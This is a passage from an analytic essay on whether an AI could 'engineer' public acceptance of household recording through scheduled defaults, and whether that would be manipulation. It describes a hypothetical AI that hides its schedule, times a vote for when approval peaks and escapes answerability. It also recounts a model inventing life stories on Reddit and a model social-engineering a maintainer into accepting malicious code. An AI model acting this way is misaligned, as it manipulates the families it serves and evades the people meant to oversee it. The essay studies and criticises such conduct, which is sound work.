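Even if AI already out-argues champion debaters in experiments, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of such persuasion in the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three voters in every thousand. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also had limited reach. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

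The election result is weaker evidence than it looks, because polls miss for many reasons and people watch or ignore AI-made advertisements like any others. The text messages are more informative because they used a chatbot in a way that works well in experiments, but they come from a single campaign.

Simon explains the gap mainly by attention. Volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to talk, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. Reaching people also uses up much of the money that AI saves. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching them, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

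Laboratory tests could also understate what AI can do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch compares two tests of the same OpenAI model. When paid raters judged its written arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it reached the 98th, partly by inventing life stories, such as being a rape victim. But people on that forum had come looking for arguments, so the result doesn't show that AI can get the attention of people who haven't. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

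An AI that arranges circumstances needs much less of people's attention than one that argues. A default works on a family that never reads the settings, and the experiments on time pressure suggest that defaults work best on people who don't stop to think. Tadepalli explicitly leaves aside an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, and Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect. Their case against alarm is therefore a good one for chatbots that argue, but it is little evidence either way about history B. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar distinction. It finds no clear examples so far of easy, scalable ways to influence people, but suggests that long hours with AI companions and assistants could create some.

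Such an AI needs control instead. Hackenburg and colleagues list login and verification systems as a barrier that may keep a persuasive AI away from its targets. This barrier is higher for the AI in history B, because it has to run people's homes and not just send them messages. Families would have to let it in, although millions might do so for the calendar. Attention also matters again at the end, because a vote on whole-day recording would make many people think about it for the first time.

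### Ten small steps

Whether small effects accumulate matters more than the size of any one of them. Suppose the AI takes ten steps towards shared memory, each of which would move average opinion by 0.16 standard deviations. As before, 15% of people approve at the start and opinions follow a bell curve. The first step raises approval to 19%. If a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives from each step to the next, the total shift after ten steps is

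0.16 × (1 + r + r² + … + r⁹).

| What happens between steps | Total shift, in standard deviations | Approval after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades (r = 1) | 1.60 | 71% |
| A tenth fades (r = 0.9) | 1.04 | 50% |
| A fifth fades (r = 0.8) | 0.71 | 37% |
| Half fades (r = 0.5) | 0.32 | 24% |
| Nothing fades, but approval can't exceed 40% | 0.78 | 40% |

The same ten steps can thus produce a comfortable majority or hardly any change, depending on how much of their effect fades between steps. If a tenth fades, the vote is a toss-up. If half fades, approval reaches 22% after three steps, and a thousand more would not lift it above 24%. If the AI then stopped, approval would fall back to 17% after two more intervals.

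The ceiling in the last row represents people with a settled objection that small steps don't change. If 60% of people have such an objection, approval stops rising at the fifth of the ten steps. If 20% do, the ceiling would be 80% and would not affect the result here.

The size of each step is just as uncertain. Ten steps that each had the same effect as the whole eight-week campaign (0.034 standard deviations) would bring approval to only 24%, even if none of the effect faded.

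Much of an argument's effect will probably fade. In the social media pilot, about 40% of the effect was gone after three weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, most of the AI's effect was gone five to ten months later. A device in the kitchen is different because the family keeps experiencing it every day. Support for Stockholm's toll kept rising for years while the toll was in force. Fading may therefore be a weak limit on an AI that changes people's surroundings. A ceiling on how much acceptance daily experience can produce could be a stronger limit. Gothenburg's drivers also lived with their charge every day, but most voters still opposed it after twenty months.

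### Backlash, rivals and detection

AI might become less persuasive if people learned to dismiss whatever it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility but note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants talked with an AI about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed the AI was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

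Few people feel strongly about when to exercise, and someone who won't argue with an assistant can still unplug it. Arranging circumstances may provoke a worse backlash than arguing does, because people can resent a change in their home even when nobody has given them an argument to dispute. A coordinated programme also risks failures that affect every household at once. If one family's recordings leaked, even households that had been happy with the device would hear about it. In the ten-step example, if nothing fades but one step goes badly enough to move opinion back by three steps' worth, approval ends at 47% and the AI loses the vote.

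Rival AI systems are a natural check on each other's arguments because they can answer them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough, including that competing AIs may not be in a position to catch each other's lies. In history B, a rival's arguments would do little to change the defaults. The family would need an assistant that doesn't record and that they could switch to without losing access to the calendar and the front door. Competition might provide one, but not if every maker profits from recordings.

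Human institutions can be a stronger limit because they set some of the circumstances. If the law fixes the date of the vote, the AI can't wait for approval to peak. If a court rules that guests must agree before anyone records them, the AI can't get around the ruling by choosing a different default. But institutions are slow and usually act only after somebody has noticed a problem.

The hardest part of preventing engineered habituation may be noticing it. When an AI tries to persuade someone through messages, anyone who reads them can recognise the attempt. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted. A schedule of defaults contains no comparable message, and each default may look harmless.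 In Dezfouli's game, an inspector who counted the rewards would have found 25 on each side. The bias was in the timing, and an inspector could detect it only by comparing the rewards with what each player was about to do.

The method Tadepalli applied to the midterms probably wouldn't reveal it either, because that method looks for a late swing that the polls partly missed. If approval of shared memory rose by a point a month for four and a half years, the polls would record the whole rise, and it would look like ordinary social change.

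## Would acceptance produced this way be manipulation?

Many people would call it manipulation if they learned how the AI in history B had brought approval of shared memory to 70%. Philosophers might hesitate, because they don't agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from when manipulation is wrong. Someone could therefore think that the AI manipulated people but acted rightly on balance.

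Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. History B is neither of these, but the same is true of wearing a good suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulation. A useful account of manipulation has to explain how history B differs from wearing the suit.

### Bypassing reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. It excludes History B, where the families discussed the recordings, argued over them and eventually voted. It also excludes most everyday manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it.

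A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. That would include history B, but also the suit and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. On his view, manipulators use people's reasoning rather than switching it off. They deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to reasons, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This fits the mother in the example if the assistant offers to replay conversations only when a replay would settle a quarrel. She reasons sensibly from what she has seen, but she reaches the AI's conclusion because the AI chose what she saw. She therefore approves of the device for a bad reason, even if it is good for her family.

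It is difficult to decide which reasons matter. A family might have little reason to want recordings by its own standards but excellent reasons by a doctor's. A theory of this kind must specify whose reasons count before it can be used to judge whether the AI led that family astray.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Deception is then only one kind of manipulation, so history B can be manipulation even though the AI never lies.

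The daughter is the clearest case of manipulation. She gave up wanting privacy because the defaults made refusal look futile, although every household could switch the device off. The father is harder to classify. He no longer notices the light, but people who live beside a railway stop hearing the trains, and that is not a fault. His inattention is a fault only if the recording should still affect what he does, such as whether he discusses his brother's debts in the kitchen.

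Some philosophers who favour this approach, including Noggle in 1996, hold that the influencer must be trying to induce a state that the influencer regards as faulty. Others hold that the state must actually be faulty. If an AI classified the daughter's change of heart as healthy adjustment, or had no view on it, only the second version would count what the AI did to her as trickery.

Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe a manipulator who uses calculated pressure to "procure or engineer the needed assent", which resembles Bernays's phrase "the engineering of consent".

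A family faces little pressure at the start of history B, since nobody minds if it declines shared reminders. The pressure is greater once every household on the street has the device and leaving the assistant means replacing the calendar and the front-door lock. On this account, the AI becomes more manipulative over the years, even if its methods stay the same. But most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, so the early steps could still be manipulative despite being gentle.

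In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. That describes a householder who keeps meaning to switch off the log of promises and never does, but not the daughter, because her judgement has changed.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Families in history B can see each device and switch, but not the schedule, the reason for each default, or the rule that sets the date of the vote, and no single household could easily work these out. History B as first described is therefore manipulation by this definition.

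It is less clear how much has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even whether it is running. They see no general answer to which kinds of ignorance matter. Almost nobody understands in detail how their assistant works, so under a demanding standard of openness nearly all AI influence would count as covert.

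Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows several cases from other philosophers. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip, though she may plainly see that he is using guilt to sway her. In another, someone openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will relapse and miss out on a promotion.

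Klenk has a further objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about these cases. If influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, whether the AI manipulates depends partly on how alert the target is. Suppose two families go through the same steps, but one finds a leaked copy of the schedule. The AI has treated both families alike, yet on the hidden-influence view it has manipulated only the family that didn't find the schedule. The view could also encourage governments to train the public to spot manipulation when they should be restraining the manipulators.

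This objection is good but not decisive. One can reply that the AI acted manipulatively towards both families but succeeded in manipulating only one, just as a liar can lie to two people and deceive only one. Klenk draws a similar distinction, and he defines only manipulative action, not being manipulated.

### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if they use some method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless influence". In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that "careless" too often made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are clever and plan with care. The AI in history B plans carefully too, but it disregards whether its steps help people see reasons.

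The definition comes with a practical test of whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk applies it to reminders in a meditation app. If the designers would have sent the reminders anyway, to keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative. The AI in history B starts with birthday recordings because few people object to them, and would do so even if they taught families nothing about living with a device that records everything. The organisers in history A chose a public trial to show people reasons for and against, so they would not have chosen a trial that showed neither.

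The test separates the two histories more cleanly than the other accounts do, but its definition is very broad. Many parents of young children and a great many sellers would count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a term of condemnation. Calling history B manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

### Arranging the vote

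The AI in history B also influences the result by holding the vote when predicted approval peaks. Several of these accounts miss this kind of influence, which need not change anybody's mind. The political scientist William Riker called this sort of tactic "structuring the world so you can win", and his examples include gerrymandering and strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such tactics to a case in which a man gets into a psychiatric ward by fooling a police officer with a fake suicide attempt. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request.

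Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for changes to what goes on inside people. On her usage, the choice of date manipulates the vote but not the voters. The defaults are harder to classify, because the AI changes people's surroundings to change their attitudes. Anne Barnhill recognises a kind of manipulation that changes people's attitudes by changing their situation. It would be odd if an AI could escape the charge of manipulation because it changed people's surroundings instead of talking to them.

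Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all these cases. Shlomo Cohen identifies manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples, with no sharp boundary. The features he looks for include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects and departures from what people would expect in the situation. History B has most of these features to a high degree, and history A has few. The ordinary meaning of "manipulation" may not allow a more precise answer.

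### Four features of AI manipulation

In a 2023 paper that predates the model of changing preferences discussed earlier, Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and ask how one could measure each in an AI system. They don't offer a definition of their own.

| Feature | Meaning | Does engineered habituation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people raises the reward the system gets in training | No, though it will often be present |
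| Intent | One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective | Usually, because arranging steps to win acceptance involves planning |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | No, since the system could publish its plan |
| Harm | The influence leaves people worse off | No, since the option could be good for them |

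A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it, and a system without one might copy manipulative behaviour from its training data, which includes novels and much of the internet. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, so removing those incentives could prevent a lot of it, however manipulation is defined.

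They use "intent" without implying that the system has a mind. The simplest definition they discuss has four conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The AI in history B meets all four. It could have proposed whole-day recording at once, and it measures approval, forecasts how approval will change, and scores higher when approval rises. Checking this in a real system would be much harder, because researchers can't directly observe what a trained model foresees.

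Harm is the most contested feature. One definition compares how well off someone is with how well off they would have been without the action. Applying it to the daughter requires guessing how she would have turned out without the AI, then choosing whether to judge the two lives by her old preferences or her new ones. Carroll and colleagues warn that such judgements will be politically fraught in realistic cases.

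Manipulation thus need not be covert or harmful, and in some cases it need not even be intended. We can therefore remove these features from history B one at a time and see whether it still counts as manipulation.

### If the AI announces the whole plan

Suppose the AI tells every household at the outset that it will begin with reminders because people rarely object to them, turn each step on by default because most people leave defaults alone, and recommend a vote when approval is highest. The hidden-influence view then gives little reason to call this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

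Neither label fits a family that reads the announcement, dislikes it, never gets around to changing the settings, and approves of the device three years later. The family didn't agree to the plan, but nobody forced it to do anything.

Experiments suggest that such families could be common. George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. Some learned about the default before choosing, and others learned afterwards and could revise their choices. The default still influenced what they chose. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosure made defaults seem fairer but did not weaken their effect. The effect did weaken when people were prompted to spell out their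 own preferences.

These results seem only partly good news for the AI. Some people who know about a default and keep it may simply not mind it, but the last finding suggests that at least some of them did have other preferences and didn't know how to correct for the default. Knowing about an influence doesn't always enable people to resist it. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, warnings also failed to prevent the shift in attitudes.

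However, these were single choices, and often hypothetical. No experiment has tested how people react when told of a series of defaults lasting years. Families might be more hostile to such an announcement than participants were to one pre-selected answer on a form, especially if they thought they could still stop the plan.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who hadn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plans. The philosopher Allen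 Wood finds it more appalling than reassuring that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

Telling people about the method in advance can still make an important difference. Someone who asks a therapist to help them get used to spiders in small steps knows the plan, and hardly anyone would call the therapist a manipulator. The patient approved of both the method and the result before the method could change them. Ashton and Franklin use permission to distinguish manipulation from self-development, and suggest that recommender systems ask for it in advance, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. They also note that a system could get round this safeguard by first changing people's preferences about how their preferences may change, and then asking. For example, an assistant that spent a year teaching families to let it guide their tastes would probably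 get their permission for further changes.

### If shared memory is good for people

Suppose that the recordings reduce quarrels and help a forgetful grandmother live at home, and that most families end up better off. These benefits make little difference to the accounts based on hiddenness or indifference. They matter more on Barnhill's account, because she defines manipulation as making people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their interest, or probably not in the particular case. The AI might then have manipulated nobody, or only the minority whom the device made worse off.

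The benefit matters more when judging whether the AI acted wrongly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. A more common view holds that strong enough reasons can outweigh a presumption against it. The usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If honest persuasion would have worked just as well, the interrogator should have used it.

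On this view, the AI in history B has a weak excuse for manipulating voters. It could have followed history A, which would have let families discover the same benefits. That would have taken some effort, and people might have voted no, but avoiding a no vote does little to justify manipulation. The excuse would be stronger if delay caused deaths, as it might with a vaccine.

Renzo also thinks manipulating people for their own good is disrespectful. The manipulator may care about their happiness, but doesn't treat them as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sarah Buss, by contrast, argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulation is a pervasive and often valuable part of human life, notably in courtship. Cohen similarly thinks it often eases social life and isn't typically bad.

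Their examples show that an absolute ban on manipulation would be absurd. They are less helpful in defending the AI, because lovers and friends usually influence each other with roughly equal means, and each can walk away. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship seems to fit better. A family takes on a household assistant to carry out its wishes. If the assistant tries to change those wishes, it violates those terms, even if the new wishes are good.

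### If no one intended the effect

An AI could produce history B because its developers rewarded customer satisfaction and training happened to favour gradual steps. No engineer would have planned to make anyone accept recording. Some definitions of manipulation require a deliberate manipulator, and here there may not be one.

Some philosophers think this demands too much intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and she seems to be manipulating them without consciously intending to. But both cases involve a person with wants, and it is disputed whether an AI has any.

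Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives an account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. On this account, a feature of a system manipulates if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of the reason the feature is there. The second condition excludes accidents. In the post's example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles the former partner he used to drink with, and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance affects Daniel without engaging his reason, but that effect is not why the stranger looks that way.

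The same condition can distinguish two versions of history B. In one, training kept the small steps because families did not object to them, so the system manipulates people whatever its makers intended. In the other, a company launched reminders first because the cameras arrived late from the factory, and families happened to get used to recording along the way. This would be acclimatization without manipulation, even though the sequence and the final approval could be identical in both versions. An investigator would therefore have to find out why the steps came in that order.

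This account also reasonably answers a worry that Carroll and colleagues raise about leaving out intent. A system that is still exploring may try a manipulative tactic once by chance, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh. If the tactic's effect on people is not why the system tried it, Cardiff University's second condition isn't met, but it is met once training keeps the tactic because it works.

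Calling the AI the manipulator doesn't necessarily excuse its makers. Cardiff University says companies have a duty to take precautions before releasing such systems, and Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for a system's safety even when the designers didn't foresee its behaviour.

### If people accepted every step

In another variant, nothing is on by default. The assistant asks before each step, and the family agrees to reminders, then birthdays, then the log, then whole days. Asking removes the default effect and much of the pressure, and the family's agreement looks like the best kind of evidence that people wanted what they got.

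Whether this is manipulation depends largely on what the family knew it was agreeing to. Someone who agrees to record birthdays hasn't agreed to a process that uses those recordings to make later ones seem normal. Medical ethicists usually hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If that is right, accepting four requests is no stronger evidence of valid consent than accepting one when the same hidden purpose shaped them all. Even if everything the family was told with each request was true, the choice of what to tell them could also have been misleading.

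But this variant can be made non-manipulative in a way that the original can't. Suppose the assistant explains where the steps may lead, and each time shows the family their first setting beside the one now on offer. Suppose it also asks what they would miss if they went back. A family that still says yes has compared the latest setting with the first. They may have grown used to recording, but it is hard to find a faulty belief, a hidden purpose or a disregard for reasons in how they came to accept it.

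### Where the accounts divide

The table applies the main accounts to history B and its variants. The "accepted" column assumes that the AI asked before each step but did not disclose its overall purpose.

| What makes influence manipulative | Original history B | Announced | Beneficial | Unintended | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deliberately makes people respond badly to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes, if it still has this effect | Yes, if they approve for bad reasons | No | Probably |
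| It aims at faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, if the AI regards them as faulty | Less often | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not | Sometimes |
| It applies pressure short of coercion | In the later steps | In the later steps | In the later steps | Disputed | Hardly |
| It is hidden (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | No | Yes | No, if hiding must be deliberate | Yes |
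| It disregards whether people see reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the system has aims | Yes |
| It bypasses reason and exists partly because it does (Cardiff University) | Yes | Yes, if it still bypasses reason | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

The accounts largely agree about the original history B, and few of the verdicts change if the option is beneficial. They disagree most when the process is announced, because they differ on whether manipulation must be hidden, and when its effects are unintended, because they differ on whether a manipulator needs intentions. These two variants are also the most likely to arise in practice. A company could meet a disclosure rule by publishing a plan that few people read, and it could truthfully say that nobody there had planned the result.

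### If some influence is unavoidable

Defenders of history B can reply that all these accounts ask for something impossible, because people always choose in some setting and someone has to arrange it. The best-known proponents of this argument are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges. A surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria must put something at eye level. An AI that introduces shared memory likewise has to start with some feature, move at some pace, and decide what happens if a family does nothing. If it refused to plan these things, they would still influence people, but more haphazardly.

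If arranging a sequence to change people's minds is manipulation, then most education is manipulation too. Schools teach easy sums before hard ones, and Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The purpose of that software is to change pupils' beliefs. Reformers also get people used to things, as Stockholm did when it let drivers live with the congestion charge before asking them to vote on it.

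This is a strong argument against condemning all arranged familiarization, and it explains why "the AI influenced people" is a weak complaint. But it doesn't show that every arrangement is equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

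One difference between the AI and the teacher is their aim. A good maths teacher orders the exercises so that pupils can see for themselves why an answer is right, and is pleased when a pupil catches the teacher in a mistake. The AI in history B orders its steps to get people to say yes, and a family that finds a good reason to say no doesn't help it do that. Aims are often mixed, though. Many of Stockholm's politicians presumably hoped the trial would win people over, so a wish to persuade can't be enough to condemn an arrangement.

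It also matters how much of the setting one party controls. Some influence is unavoidable, because somebody has to choose each default, but that doesn't justify letting the party that wants a proposal accepted choose all the defaults, along with the evidence, the alternatives and the date of the vote. A teacher doesn't have that much control, because pupils also have other teachers, parents and books. Stockholm's drivers heard from the congestion charge's opponents throughout, and the roads were toll-free again when they voted.

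Finally, those who arrange a setting differ in how answerable they are for it. A cafeteria manager can explain why the fruit is at eye level, and customers who find the explanation insulting can complain or eat elsewhere. Voters can remove a city government that rigs a trial. In history B, nobody is in a position to demand the AI's reasons for a default or to overrule it. If someone asked why the vote was held in a particular week, an honest answer would be that approval was about to decline.

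Answerability is also the safeguard that engineered habituation can most easily weaken. By the time of the vote, the people who would have to complain include the father who no longer notices the light and the daughter who thinks privacy is childish. They might hear the AI's reasons in full and find nothing wrong with them. Answerability would be an effective check only if someone demanded those reasons before the first default was switched on.

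## Which features of the process make getting used to something legitimate?

If people who have got used to recording see nothing wrong with how it happened, that is only weak evidence that the process was acceptable. Asking whether shared memory is good for them doesn't help much either, because the process also changed what they count as good. Several philosophers have therefore looked for criteria that concern only how someone came to hold an attitude. Such criteria could settle whether the 70% in history B is manufactured consent.

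### Directing the change and being able to stop it

Nora Ammann, who wrote the essays on AI and value change mentioned earlier, proposed such a criterion in 2023. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions. Just as a fairly elected government can govern badly, a person can legitimately come to hold a bad value.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend, who loves the music, hears something he is missing. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but eventually he loves jazz as much as she does. The second, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. The third, Finley, has no particular opinion of jazz until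 a video platform's recommender starts showing clips about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on the subject.

Ammann thinks the concert-goer's change was legitimate and Elsa's was not. In her view, legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. The concert-goer could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone freely to the cult's first meetings, but its methods then undermined her ability to decide whether to continue. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz. The platform also chose the clips partly for commercial reasons and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Ammann allows for such cases because she thinks legitimacy may come in degrees.

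History B is closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's. Each family can stop the process by switching off any step. But families have much less power to redirect it, because they can't ask for an alternative to whole-day recording if they don't know it is coming. Volunteers in history A chose to take part and could leave at any time, though they did not design the trial.

Readers of Ammann's essay found cases that her criterion handles badly. One pointed out that people's values shift whenever they join a new social group. At first they only pretend to share the group's values, but others notice the pretence, so they come to hold the values sincerely. Few people direct this process, yet it usually seems harmless. The daughter in history B may have changed in a similar way when every household on her street got the device.

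The same reader tried several other criteria and found a problem with each. A rule against any substance that enters the brain and alters what someone wants would exclude heroin, but also antidepressants. Making an exception for drugs taken voluntarily solves that problem, but a patient might have a rare reaction that nobody expected. Perhaps, then, people must approve of the change in advance. But the reader imagined a pill that makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer and pays them $1 million. Someone might accept one pill for the money, and each pill makes the next more acceptable. Through this staged familiarization, they could approve of every step in advance and still end up as a murderer.

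Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Addiction treatment might be like this if it works only when patients can't leave in the first week. Ammann saw the appeal of the example but kept her criterion, partly because nobody knows what a person would approve of on full reflection, and there may be more than one answer. She accepts that it will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

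Ammann says that self-determination is not a complete account of legitimacy, and she wants to test it against parenting and education. These are hard cases because children don't choose school and have no right to leave it, yet most adults are glad someone taught them to read. So a lack of control doesn't always make a change illegitimate.

### Learning how one came to accept something

The philosopher John Christman asks what people would think if they examined how their attitudes developed. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes the conditions Christman proposed in 1991. People are autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had been attending. Nothing can have inhibited their self-reflection, which must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

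Christman later revised this test, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the 2009 version, which concerns people's basic values and commitments. A commitment passes if the person would not feel alienated from it if they reflected on it critically, under varied conditions and with an adequate account of how it arose. Feeling alienated means feeling constrained by the commitment and firmly wanting to be rid of it. The person must also be competent to act on the commitment and to reflect on it, and nothing may distort the imagined reflection.

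This test works well for Elsa if she would want to lose her love of jazz once she learned that it came from drugs. It also works for the mother in history B. If she learns that the assistant offered replays only when they would settle a quarrel, she has good reason to distrust her favourable impression of the device.

The two versions of the test can give different results for the daughter. Under the 1991 version, the result depends on whether she would have resisted while her view was changing. She used to value conversations that her parents couldn't replay, so she would probably have resisted if she had seen the whole schedule, but she might not have if she had thought only about the step from recording birthdays to keeping a log of promises. The result therefore depends on how much of the history counts as "the process". Under the 2009 version, she considers the history as the person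 she is now. She now thinks privacy is childish, so she may feel no more alienated than an adult who learns that her parents once tricked her into liking vegetables.

Christman could reply that the AI distorted her reflection, which would violate his last condition. That may be true, but to show it we would need to know which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the test.

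Quante also argues that the test is too weak if "alienation" means only deep alienation, because only people so divided that they can't present a settled sense of themselves would fail it. Including milder forms would make the test too demanding, since most people are uneasy about some of their own traits. A family that is slightly embarrassed about how it came to accept recording would fall somewhere in between. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, a review of Christman's 2009 book, also argues that the test should require more than hypothetical reflection. It points out that people could count as autonomous under this test even if they couldn't give up their commitments. Ammann would count that inability against legitimacy.

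Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous and to examine specific challenges to that presumption. There are many grounds for such a challenge in history B, but someone would have to find out about the schedule before raising them.

### Acceptance that power produces for itself

Bernard Williams (2005) sets out what he calls the critical theory principle in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if the power itself produced that acceptance. Williams thinks the principle is sound but admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power.

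In an earlier book, he turned the principle into a question about whether a group would give up a belief if its members properly understood how they came to hold it. He imagines disadvantaged people who believe that their society is just. They realise they believe this only because members of the powerful group taught them to. They see that these teachers have the authority to say so only if the society is just. Finally, they see that the powerful group benefits from the belief, and that the teachers would have good motives for teaching it even if it were false. They are left with no independent reason to believe it.

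Pupils also learn mathematics from people who have power over them, so Williams needed to explain why the same reasoning doesn't discredit mathematics. He answers that nobody has an obvious reason to teach false arithmetic, and that the lessons give pupils ways to check the results without relying on the teacher. This seems the most useful part of his account for engineered habituation. Families in history A can check their impressions of the device against independent findings, while families in history B have far fewer ways to check, because the AI chooses which replays it offers, when each step comes and which neighbours get the device first.

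Williams's principle may not strictly apply to history B, because every household can switch the device off, so the AI's power is not clearly coercive. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, gives a reason for a broader version. Beliefs that support a hierarchy should not be produced by that hierarchy, because the powerful would then be judging their own case. His example is the belief that "father knows best" when a patriarchal family has instilled it. He argues that this origin makes the belief unreliable, whether or not it is also unfair. The same concern arises in history B if the AI manages the recordings, because people who approve of shared memory are then also approving a larger role for the AI.

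Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads Williams's principle as a ban on circular justification, and argues that people can accept power for circular reasons without that power dominating them. The counterexample draws on social psychologists' finding that people tend to favour their own group. The way a state treats outsiders can make citizens feel they share an identity with their rulers, and they may accept the state because of it. The state's power then helps to produce their acceptance, but the state has exercised that power over outsiders.

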